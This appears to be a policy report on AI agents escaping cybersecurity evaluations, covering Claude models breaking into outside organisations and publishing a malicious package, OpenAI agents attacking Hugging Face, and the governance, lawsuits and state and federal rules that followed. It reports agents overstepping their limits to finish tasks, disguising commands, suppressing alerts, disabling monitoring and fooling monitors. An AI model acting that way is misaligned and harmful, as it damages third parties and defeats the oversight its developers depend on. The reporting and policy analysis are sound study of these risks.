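OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching 141,006 evaluation runs on 23 July and halted all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April. It notified the organisations on 27 July, although it could not immediately reach one of them, and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July.

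The Anthropic incidents had a different cause from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company that built the evaluations, had left the connection open. Each model worked alone. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed in the hour or so it was online.

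In August, Anthropic staff gathering transcripts for METR found a fourth incident, from January, that the company's first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. It later concluded that it had trusted those statements too much, and that the models had reasoned recklessly and with a bias towards finishing the task.

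Anthropic agreed to broader terms with METR than OpenAI had. The investigation was to run for at least eight weeks, and employees could share confidential information with the investigators.

OpenAI's staff received warnings and misjudged them, while Anthropic's were not watching closely enough to receive any. Anthropic moved quickly once it began searching, notifying the victims within four days, but it searched only because its competitor OpenAI had gone public. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions and might never have known about them without OpenAI's disclosure.

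### OpenAI's reply and its changes

After California sued OpenAI over the attack in November, company spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the case appeared to single OpenAI out for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Disclosures from Anthropic and Meta support his reply. Meta said that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

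The reply is fair about the models, since several companies have trained agents that will attack real systems to finish a task. But it is not a defense of OpenAI's management, whose staff had seen the warnings. California also disputes how much the company has disclosed, alleging that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

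OpenAI acknowledged in August that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". It shut down the prototype, isolated its research systems more strictly and began training models to stop when a task is impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI's main new safeguard is wider use of AI monitors that read a model's written reasoning and actions. It already had such monitors but did not run them on the evaluations behind the attack. It now requires them for training and evaluation whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

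That estimate comes from replaying an incident that OpenAI had already studied closely, and new incidents may be harder to catch. Fortune (2026) questioned the approach because Greenblatt had found AI analysis of the transcripts often wrong or overconfident. This only partly weakens the case for the approach, since raising an alarm is easier than reconstructing a complicated attack. It is more worrying that when Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on its own incidents, they missed the one with the malicious package, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. Boone also reported that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

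On 27 June an alarm went off and people decided to carry on, so better alarms alone would not have changed the outcome. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, under which responders should pause the work when in doubt, addresses that mistake more directly. The company is also working on a way to shut down evaluations automatically if nobody responds. A new protocol will specify which incidents staff must escalate, who can stop or restart the work, and who coordinates any notice to affected parties. OpenAI's published outline does not specify how serious an incident must be before staff have to inform the Safety and Security Committee or a regulator.

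## Can state attorneys general enforce OpenAI's safety promises?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware can take OpenAI to court over some of its safety promises, because a charity controls the company and state attorneys general supervise charities. No court is known to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI kept those promises. When California sued in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, it used laws on unfair business practices and public nuisances, which apply to all companies.

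### Why two states supervise OpenAI's charity

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, benefits all of humanity. A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors for neglecting its purpose, so state law gives that job to the attorney general. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice noted in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) that OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

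California also has a claim because OpenAI has its headquarters and assets there. Its attorney general supervises charities that do business in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. In a petition accusing OpenAI of misusing its charitable assets, the San Francisco Foundation cited California rulings that a charity's assets must serve its stated purpose and that the attorney general has a duty to ensure they do.

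This branch of law became important to AI safety when OpenAI tried to restructure. In December 2024 it proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The charity would have lost control of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October. She and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to change the plan. In the version that took effect on 28 October 2025, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the sole power to appoint the company's directors. Each attorney general agreed not to object, in return for a list of commitments.

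The Foundation's power to appoint directors gives it less control than it seems to, because shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) pointed out that investors could use the removal power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission.

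### What the California memorandum requires

The agreement between Bonta and OpenAI is a six-page memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025 (California Attorney General's Office, 2025). It creates obligations that a court can examine, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent.

Under paragraph 8, the company's charter must require directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. If a month's delay would make a model safer but lose OpenAI a large contract, the directors may not count the lost contract against the delay. Directors of an ordinary PBC would have to balance the two.

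A weakness of the rule is that directors can often use the mission itself to justify a quick launch. They might argue that delay would deny people a useful medical tool or let a less careful rival take the lead. An attorney general who suspected that money was the real reason would need emails, minutes or testimony to prove it.

Paragraph 9 keeps the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) within the Foundation and gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The company and the Foundation must put this right in a contract and send a copy to the attorney general. The committee's remit includes safety practices in both developing and deploying models, so it appears to cover internal tests like the one that led to the July attack. But neither the contract nor the 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's authority is public, so outsiders cannot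 tell whether OpenAI needed the committee's approval to restart its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July.

Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model falls below OpenAI's own risk thresholds. This partly makes up for the company's freedom to set those thresholds, because the committee can still stop a model if executives set one too high. The Foundation must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

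Several other terms are meant to keep the Foundation independent and the state informed. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receive the information its directors get. Paragraph 14 requires that, within a year, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Paragraph 17 requires a public report at least once a year on the company's progress toward its mission.

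Under paragraph 18 of the memorandum, members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff must be available at least quarterly. OpenAI must also provide timely information about its operations. The paragraph does not mention the SSC, so the state has no guaranteed meeting with the directors who know most about safety decisions. The attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense only to review certain major changes, such as a sale of control, and not to check a safety test.

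Paragraph 24 of the memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, but the memorandum sets no fines, so a judge who found a breach would have to choose the remedy. Some breaches would be easy to prove, such as a missing annual report. *Not For Private Gain* describes a second route, through charity law. An attorney general could act if the committee, for commercial reasons, failed to stop a dangerous release, because its members would have breached their duties to the Foundation. Such a case would be more important for safety but much harder to prove.

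Publishing a promise under the memorandum does not always make it binding. The memorandum requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, which includes a pledge that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and help it. Not For Private Gain argues that this pledge would bind the company only if OpenAI also wrote it into the certificate of incorporation, which it has not done.

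Delaware secured nearly the same terms, including the mission-only rule, the committee's power to halt releases, and advance notice of significant governance changes. Its agreement is still useful because OpenAI is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law defines its directors' duties. The agreement also gives Delaware's attorney general grounds to act if California's loses interest or accepts a weak settlement.

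### The first year's record

OpenAI has met some of these commitments, but outsiders cannot check most of them. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments in the memorandum. It rated OpenAI compliant on five and presumed it compliant on eight more, often because there was no public sign of a breach. It listed three as potentially breached, including the mission-only rule, and found the rest partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The group opposed the restructuring, but its ratings are fairly cautious.

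| Paragraph | Commitment | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Only the mission counts on safety | The rule is in the company's charter, but directors' reasons for particular decisions are private |
| 9 | The SSC has an approval right | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| 11 | The SSC can halt a release | The committee has formally requested two delays |
| 14 | A second director serves only the Foundation | A possible candidate joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 |
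| 17 | The company reports publicly every year | OpenAI had published no report by early September 2026 |
| 18 | OpenAI meets the attorney general's office regularly | The dates and content of any meetings are private |

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is still the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Kolter described *requests* for delay, which management did not resist. Either the committee has enough influence that it only needs to ask, or it has not yet faced an executive determined to refuse. OpenAI has not identified the models involved or explained the committee's concerns, so outsiders cannot judge whether the committee intervened at the right times.

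Critics doubt that the committee has enough support to do more. In early September the Foundation had no chief executive and no known oversight staff. At the same trial Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Taylor was answering a question about safety researchers, so the remark does not prove that the Foundation neglects oversight, but it fits poorly with an agreement that makes the Foundation's committee the final check on the company.

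The Foundation could fix a staff shortage itself. Under paragraph 13, the company must supply the staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. If the committee lacks staff, it may be because the board has not asked for them.

The overlap between the two boards might explain why. In early September, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so if the Foundation had overruled the company, most of its directors would have been overruling a board they belonged to. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, which may help a conscientious director but does not remove the conflict. The Foundation also has a financial reason to favour growth, because it will receive extra shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years.

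In July, OpenAI named David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both the Foundation's board and the company's, as Dina reported in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (2026). The appointments therefore did not reduce the overlap between the two boards. Not For Private Gain objected that Vélez's and Vince's banks are significant OpenAI customers.

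In September OpenAI added Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board and to the SSC. Christiano helped invent a leading method of training language models from human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021 and later founded a research centre that studies whether models could threaten their creators. When he joined, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level. He has the expertise to question safety staff and appears willing to disagree with management.

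It is less clear whether Christiano's appointment satisfies paragraph 14. Reports of it mention only the Foundation's board, not whether he also joined the company's. Delaware asked for two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the company's board, so Christiano would count if he stays off it. California, however, asked for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit) besides Kolter. If "current" means someone who was already a director in October 2025, an existing director would have to leave the company's board instead. Bonta could reasonably accept Christiano anyway, since a newcomer may be more independent than someone who has served on both boards.

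The first annual report should have appeared around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, although the memorandum gives no exact date. It is unclear whether OpenAI has published one since September. Not For Private Gain wants the report to explain what the committee knew before the July attack, when it has delayed models and what staff it has. The memorandum requires none of those details, so a promotional account of OpenAI's good works might satisfy its wording.

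### California's lawsuit

Bonta's office opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September 2026 (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November, it sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco.

California makes two legal claims in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing safeguards and missing or ignoring signs that agents had escaped. The second is public nuisance, a long-established claim against conduct that interferes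 with rights a community shares. The state argues that hospitals, businesses and governments should not have to pay to protect themselves from an AI company's unsafe experiments.

California also alleges that OpenAI failed to provide the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). The framework is a company policy, so breaking it is not automatically illegal. But if OpenAI told customers that it followed the policy when it did not, the state can argue that it deceived them. Consumer law can therefore make a voluntary safety promise enforceable after the fact.

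OpenAI allegedly admitted to more than 80 incidents of lost control but had made 27 public. The gap matters, but it does not by itself prove deception, because OpenAI may have had no duty to publish every incident and some may have been minor. The state's case would be stronger if it could show that OpenAI's public statements gave a false impression of how often its controls failed.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants the company to repay money it obtained improperly, give up any profits from the violations and pay penalties. Xinhua reported that the penalty is $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants together would owe $400,000, which is trivial compared with the Foundation's stake of nearly $200 billion in the company. The total could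 be much larger if the court counted each misleading statement, or each customer who relied on one, as a violation.

A court order could matter far more than the penalties because a judge could require particular safeguards during training and testing, which OpenAI now chooses for itself. Headwaters Wire reported that the company announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, the day after the subpoena. If a court order set conditions for resuming such work, OpenAI would have to satisfy a judge as well as its own staff.

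OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit singled the company out. He told Boone that since July OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, citing detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also said the company had worked constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to do so.

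California describes that cooperation very differently. It says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Pusateri has a point about the July attack, since OpenAI's public reports on it were unusually detailed, but those reports don't resolve the complaint about the dozens of other incidents. The dispute also suggests that paragraph 18 has worked poorly, since the state had to use subpoenas, and then a lawsuit, to seek information about operations that OpenAI had already promised to provide in good time.

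Bonta blamed the attack on an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The warnings in June and July support the argument that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble, but they are weaker evidence of motive because the responders may have misjudged what they saw.

### The memorandum and SB 53 in the case

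The first page of the complaint does not cite the memorandum or SB 53 as a basis for the suit, and the state's introduction to its case does not mention them. SB 53 could still support the suit, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, which can include breaches of other laws.

Using older laws to bring a claim about deceptive statements makes sense because it avoids two problems with a claim under SB 53. The July attack may not have been an incident that SB 53 required OpenAI to report, and the Preparedness Framework is not the framework OpenAI designated under that law.

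A claim under the memorandum would focus on the Foundation and its directors. California might have to show that the committee knew about the danger and failed to act, or that directors considered profit when the charter barred it. The evidence for either is mostly inside OpenAI, but the lawsuit could provide it for a later charity case if it forces the company to hand over committee records. The memorandum would not prevent such a case, since the attorney general expressly reserved all rights.

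The attorney general is supposed to protect the Foundation's charitable assets for the public, but a lawsuit naming the Foundation as a defendant could reduce those assets. An order that changed how OpenAI tests models would serve the attorney general's duties to protect the charity and enforce the law better than a large payment from the Foundation.

### Why the arrangement does not transfer to other companies

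No charity controls Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI the way the Foundation controls OpenAI, so state attorneys general can't use charity law to supervise these companies' safety committees. Anthropic comes closest, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect directors, but no state has secured the Trust's powers in a public agreement.

A public benefit corporation does not fill the gap. Not For Private Gain argued that if the charity had lost control under OpenAI's abandoned 2024 plan, only shareholders could have sued the company for grossly disregarding its mission. Shareholders have little reason to sue over a fast launch that they profit from.

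California and Delaware also had unusual bargaining power because OpenAI wanted their assurance that they would not object to its restructuring. Other developers have not needed anything similar. The states have already given up that advantage with OpenAI, although a stock market listing could restore some of it. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or a material cut in its rights. The Economic Security Project reported that a coalition including Economic Security California has asked Bonta to revisit the agreement before any listing.

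The legal claims in California's lawsuit are easier to reuse, because any state with similar laws can bring them against any developer that does business there. Florida has no special authority over OpenAI's charity, but it sued the company and Altman personally in June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office accused them of hiding ChatGPT's risks and suppressing internal safety warnings in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm from the chatbot when California filed its case.

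These lawsuits usually come after the harm, while the SSC can stop a release beforehand. Deception claims also depend on what a company has promised, so developers may respond by promising less. Public nuisance claims avoid that problem, but judges would have to decide, without much precedent, how much danger a company may create while testing an AI model.

Neither approach does much for people outside the United States. California alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked foreign government databases that held sensitive health information. Those governments are not parties to the memorandum and cannot enforce it. Their citizens are among the Foundation's beneficiaries, but the officials who can act for them under charity law answer to voters in California and Delaware.

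## What do US state laws and federal agreements require?

US state laws require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report certain incidents. The main federal agreement, the White House accord of September 2026, is a set of promises with no penalties, but it covers the Hugging Face attack more directly than California's SB 53 does. The accord's six signatories promised to stop their models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. SB 53 carries penalties, but it probably did not even require OpenAI to report the attack.

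### Who SB 53 covers

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is a deliberately modest law. An analysis for the California Assembly called it "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by state senator Scott Wiener to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models, and asked a group of experts to propose a policy instead. Wiener's SB 53 followed the group's final report of June 2025. Newsom presented the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

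The law defines two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more computing power than the law's threshold. That total includes later fine-tuning, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting its training into stages. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates matters for a developer such as xAI, which belongs to the much larger SpaceX.

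| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers |
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Large frontier developers |
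| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers |

SB 53's penalty clause, however, applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded start-up could train a frontier model long before reaching that threshold. If it then hid a critical safety incident, it would break the law, but the Attorney General could not seek the penalty. The state might have to argue that the breach was an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law, which it has used against OpenAI.

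SB 53 defines developers by the models they train and their revenue, not by where they are based, so a Chinese or European company could qualify. But California would struggle to collect a penalty from a developer with no staff, assets or customers in the state.

The definitions may also become outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing power. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can change the definitions. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered. They cannot easily do so now, because developers often keep their computing totals secret.

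### What a framework must contain

A large developer's framework must describe how the company handles ten matters. It must set out the thresholds at which a model's capability could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that apply at each threshold, and how the company reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively internally. It must cover the company's governance, response to incidents, use of outside assessors and protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It must also explain how the company manages risks from internal use, when it updates the framework, and how it incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

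SB 53 requires companies to describe each matter but sets no minimum for most of them. Suppose one company writes that an outside laboratory will test every model that crosses its hacking threshold, and another writes that it may consult outside experts where appropriate. If both release such a model without outside testing, only the first has broken its framework and faces a penalty under SB 53. This gives lawyers a reason to replace "will" with "may". Stelling and colleagues found such weak wording in many frameworks before SB 53 took effect.

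Publication partly offsets this incentive, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the frameworks and ask why one company promises less than another. Companies must also review their frameworks at least once a year. When they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. That delay creates a small loophole, because a company could loosen a rule, release a model under the looser rule and explain the change a few weeks later.

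A company that redacts a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years. The Attorney General can then demand that text in an investigation. The law also excuses a company's false statements if it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. An honest mistake about what a model can do should therefore not lead to a penalty, but a statement that contradicts the company's own test results might.

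### Which incidents the state hears about

SB 53 counts four kinds of critical safety incident: catastrophic harm; a loss of control that injures someone; a model's deception of its developer, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk; and unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury.

Companies must normally send reports to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but if they discover an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

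These categories leave out some events that a government would surely want to know about. If foreign spies copied the weights of the most capable model in California and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not require a report. The law's separate whistleblower chapter does cover weight theft that damages property, so an employee might be protected for reporting an incident that the company does not have to report. There is no obvious reason for the difference.

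The July attack may have fallen into a similar gap. KQED read SB 53 as not requiring a report, partly because the attack arose in a safety evaluation. That reason is disputable, because the exception for evaluations applies only to tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and ExploitGym tested hacking. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents had disguised their commands, so California could argue that the exception does not apply. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is difficult because the disguises were small in scale.

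The deadline also starts only when the company discovers the incident. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June but did not connect the company to the attack until 19–21 July. A reporting law can do little about warnings that staff misjudge unless it also covers near misses. Aviation regulators collect near-miss reports for this reason. SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents involving less powerful models but has no similar provision for near misses.

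Members of the public can report incidents too, so a company in Hugging Face's position could report one to the state without waiting for the developer. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but can choose whether to review the public's. It may pass developers' reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The law does not mention foreign governments, although AI agents can attack computers in any country.

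Under the law, the public will get only an annual summary without company names, starting on 1 January 2027. Anonymity may encourage companies to be frank. But there are so few frontier developers that readers may guess who was involved in a serious incident, so the office may say very little.

Under SB 53, California can let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The federal rule can be a guidance document with no legal force. If a company chose to follow that guidance, breaking it would violate SB 53 and could bring a penalty under state law.

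### Models that never leave the company

Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to somebody else. The company therefore does not have to publish a report on a model that only its staff use, however capable the model is, or on one that it shares with an outside laboratory mainly for testing. The prototype behind most of the damage in July was one of these unreleased models.

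The law requires a company's framework to explain how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk, normally every three months.

This is one of the law's more valuable parts because the most capable models often remain inside a company for months before release. But the state receives only summaries, and a summary of an assessment from early April could legally reach the office in July. The law sets no minimum number of assessments and does not expressly allow the office to request the full assessments or inspect the company's systems.

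Within the office, only staff with a specific need to know may see the summaries. A good argument for this secrecy is that a frank assessment might show an attacker where a company's defences are weakest. This secrecy also means that outsiders cannot tell whether the office reads the summaries critically or just files them.

### The logic of trusting companies first

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, defends the design of SB 53 as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate AI too early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for clear evidence, people may suffer serious harm first. The report proposes letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies'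 claims. Legislators can then use that evidence to write better rules.

The argument is strongest for technical limits and weaker for procedures. If a legislature had written a list of tests for dangerous hacking into law in 2024, the list would have been out of date by 2026. But legislators can require that somebody independent read the test results, or that staff tell the board when agents take over a server, without knowing how the next model will work.

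The "verify" half also needs more work. Singer and colleagues write that California must strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, which could make capabilities grow very quickly. The law's effect will depend heavily on how officials implement it, including how detailed they require frameworks to be and how they separate urgent incident reports from minor ones. A strict reading of "describe" could still make vague frameworks harder to defend.

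One of the report's contributors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These moves show how small the field is. California needs people with this expertise to check the AI companies that are also trying to hire them.

### New York and Illinois

Singer and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is stricter than California's law in two respects. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining it had occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, as in California, but it rises to $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027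 and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services.

The shorter deadline would not have brought earlier news of the July attack, because OpenAI announced its role within about two days of making the connection. Neither law would have required it to report that quickly, even if the attack had counted as a reportable incident. The deadline matters more for companies that would rather not disclose an incident. The higher penalty for repeated failures is still small for companies of this size.

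New York's oversight office may matter more than the fines. The office is part of a financial regulator, which is used to examining firms year after year, whereas California sends its incident reports to an agency that mainly deals with disasters. The benefit depends on whether the new office hires people who can understand a safety evaluation.

When several states have similar laws, a single weak regulator matters less, because one attorney general may act when another does not. But developers have to file duplicate paperwork and may face conflicting definitions. Companies cite these problems when they argue for a single federal standard, though their argument is weaker because Congress does not have one ready.

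### Federal testing without a veto

Before the White House accord, federal oversight of frontier models depended mainly on voluntary access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the government's main testing body for advanced AI. In August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Under such an agreement, its staff can warn the company about dangerous capabilities they find, but they cannot order it to delay a release.

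A June 2026 executive order took the same approach to models with strong hacking abilities. It created a 30-day window in which developers could give national security agencies early access. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that participation was voluntary and that the order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

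Early access is still useful because officials who know that a model can find flaws in widely used software have time to arrange repairs. A company may also listen more readily to a private warning from an intelligence agency than to a public critic. But the arrangement covers models headed for release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm during testing, and one was a prototype with no launch date, so there was no release to prompt a review.

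### The four promises in the White House accord

President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, after some of those companies had themselves called for slower development. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". As Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reported, each company promised four layers of control:

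1. Internal controls will monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches its developer's intentions, during both training and deployment. They will cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team will have the power to ensure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
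3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the arrangement and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The sixth signatory, Jensen Huang, runs Nvidia, which mainly makes the chips the others use to train their models. Microsoft and Amazon, which develop large models of their own, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

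The first promise is broader than SB 53 because it covers training and does not depend on anyone being hurt. It also describes almost exactly what OpenAI's agents did in July. If it were law, OpenAI would have struggled to argue that it had complied.

The second promise responds to a failure inside the companies. Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the New York Times had just reported that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack. According to the newspaper, which had seen company emails, executives called for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without proper security checks. A team with enough authority might have stopped the tests, but the promise does not specify whether such a team can halt a test or whom it should tell if executives refuse to listen.

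OpenAI also has to decide which directors fulfil the fourth promise. Its existing Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit Foundation, is arguably more independent than the accord requires. At Meta, by contrast, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so directors on a nominally independent committee would owe their seats to the executive they are meant to oversee.

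Trump called the accord "morally binding". He praised the companies' "self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into models this complex. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with misuse. Duball pointed out that he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies that deceive consumers and is the agency best placed to act if a signatory falsely tells customers it has kept its promises.

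### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump soon gave the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, a role after all. On 4 October he announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Ferguson and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Two other officials, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, also lead it. The force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, meaning Congress has not given it powers to demand documents, fine a company or stop a release.

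Its members do have powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission can investigate deceptive claims, and Clayton oversees agencies that can find out a great deal about foreign attempts to steal AI models. Companies may cooperate with the force because its members hold these powers. That influence depends on the officials' priorities and could disappear if they were replaced.

The force's first "action" came within days, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) attributed this account to a State Department spokesman. As in the July attack, a model that its developer was only testing had reached a real system outside the company. The case also showed that the government can react quickly when a model reaches its own systems, but a small business or a foreign hospital would find it harder to get that attention.

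In mid-October the Super Intelligence Force adopted a charter and started a 120-day clock for its work. It told companies to report incidents and warned that a "failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). This instruction could cover incidents that SB 53 misses. But there is no fixed penalty for disobeying it, and companies would be reporting to a body whose leaders are also responsible for keeping the US ahead in AI, a goal that will sometimes conflict with safety oversight.

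### The December deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026, the force and the six companies agreed on five, which the White House published through a social media account. The deadlines make it easier to see who is late, but each leaves something important open:

| Deadline | What each company will do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop work |
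| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | When the auditor must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | When the controls must be fully in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Whether the companies' standards will match |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | What happens if the committee finds a failure |

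The promises with the earliest deadlines are the easiest to keep. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already have staff who monitor model safety, so they could meet the first deadline by reorganising or renaming a team. Hiring an auditor is a bigger step, but a company could meet that deadline by signing a contract on 31 December, even if it then gave the auditor little to examine for months.

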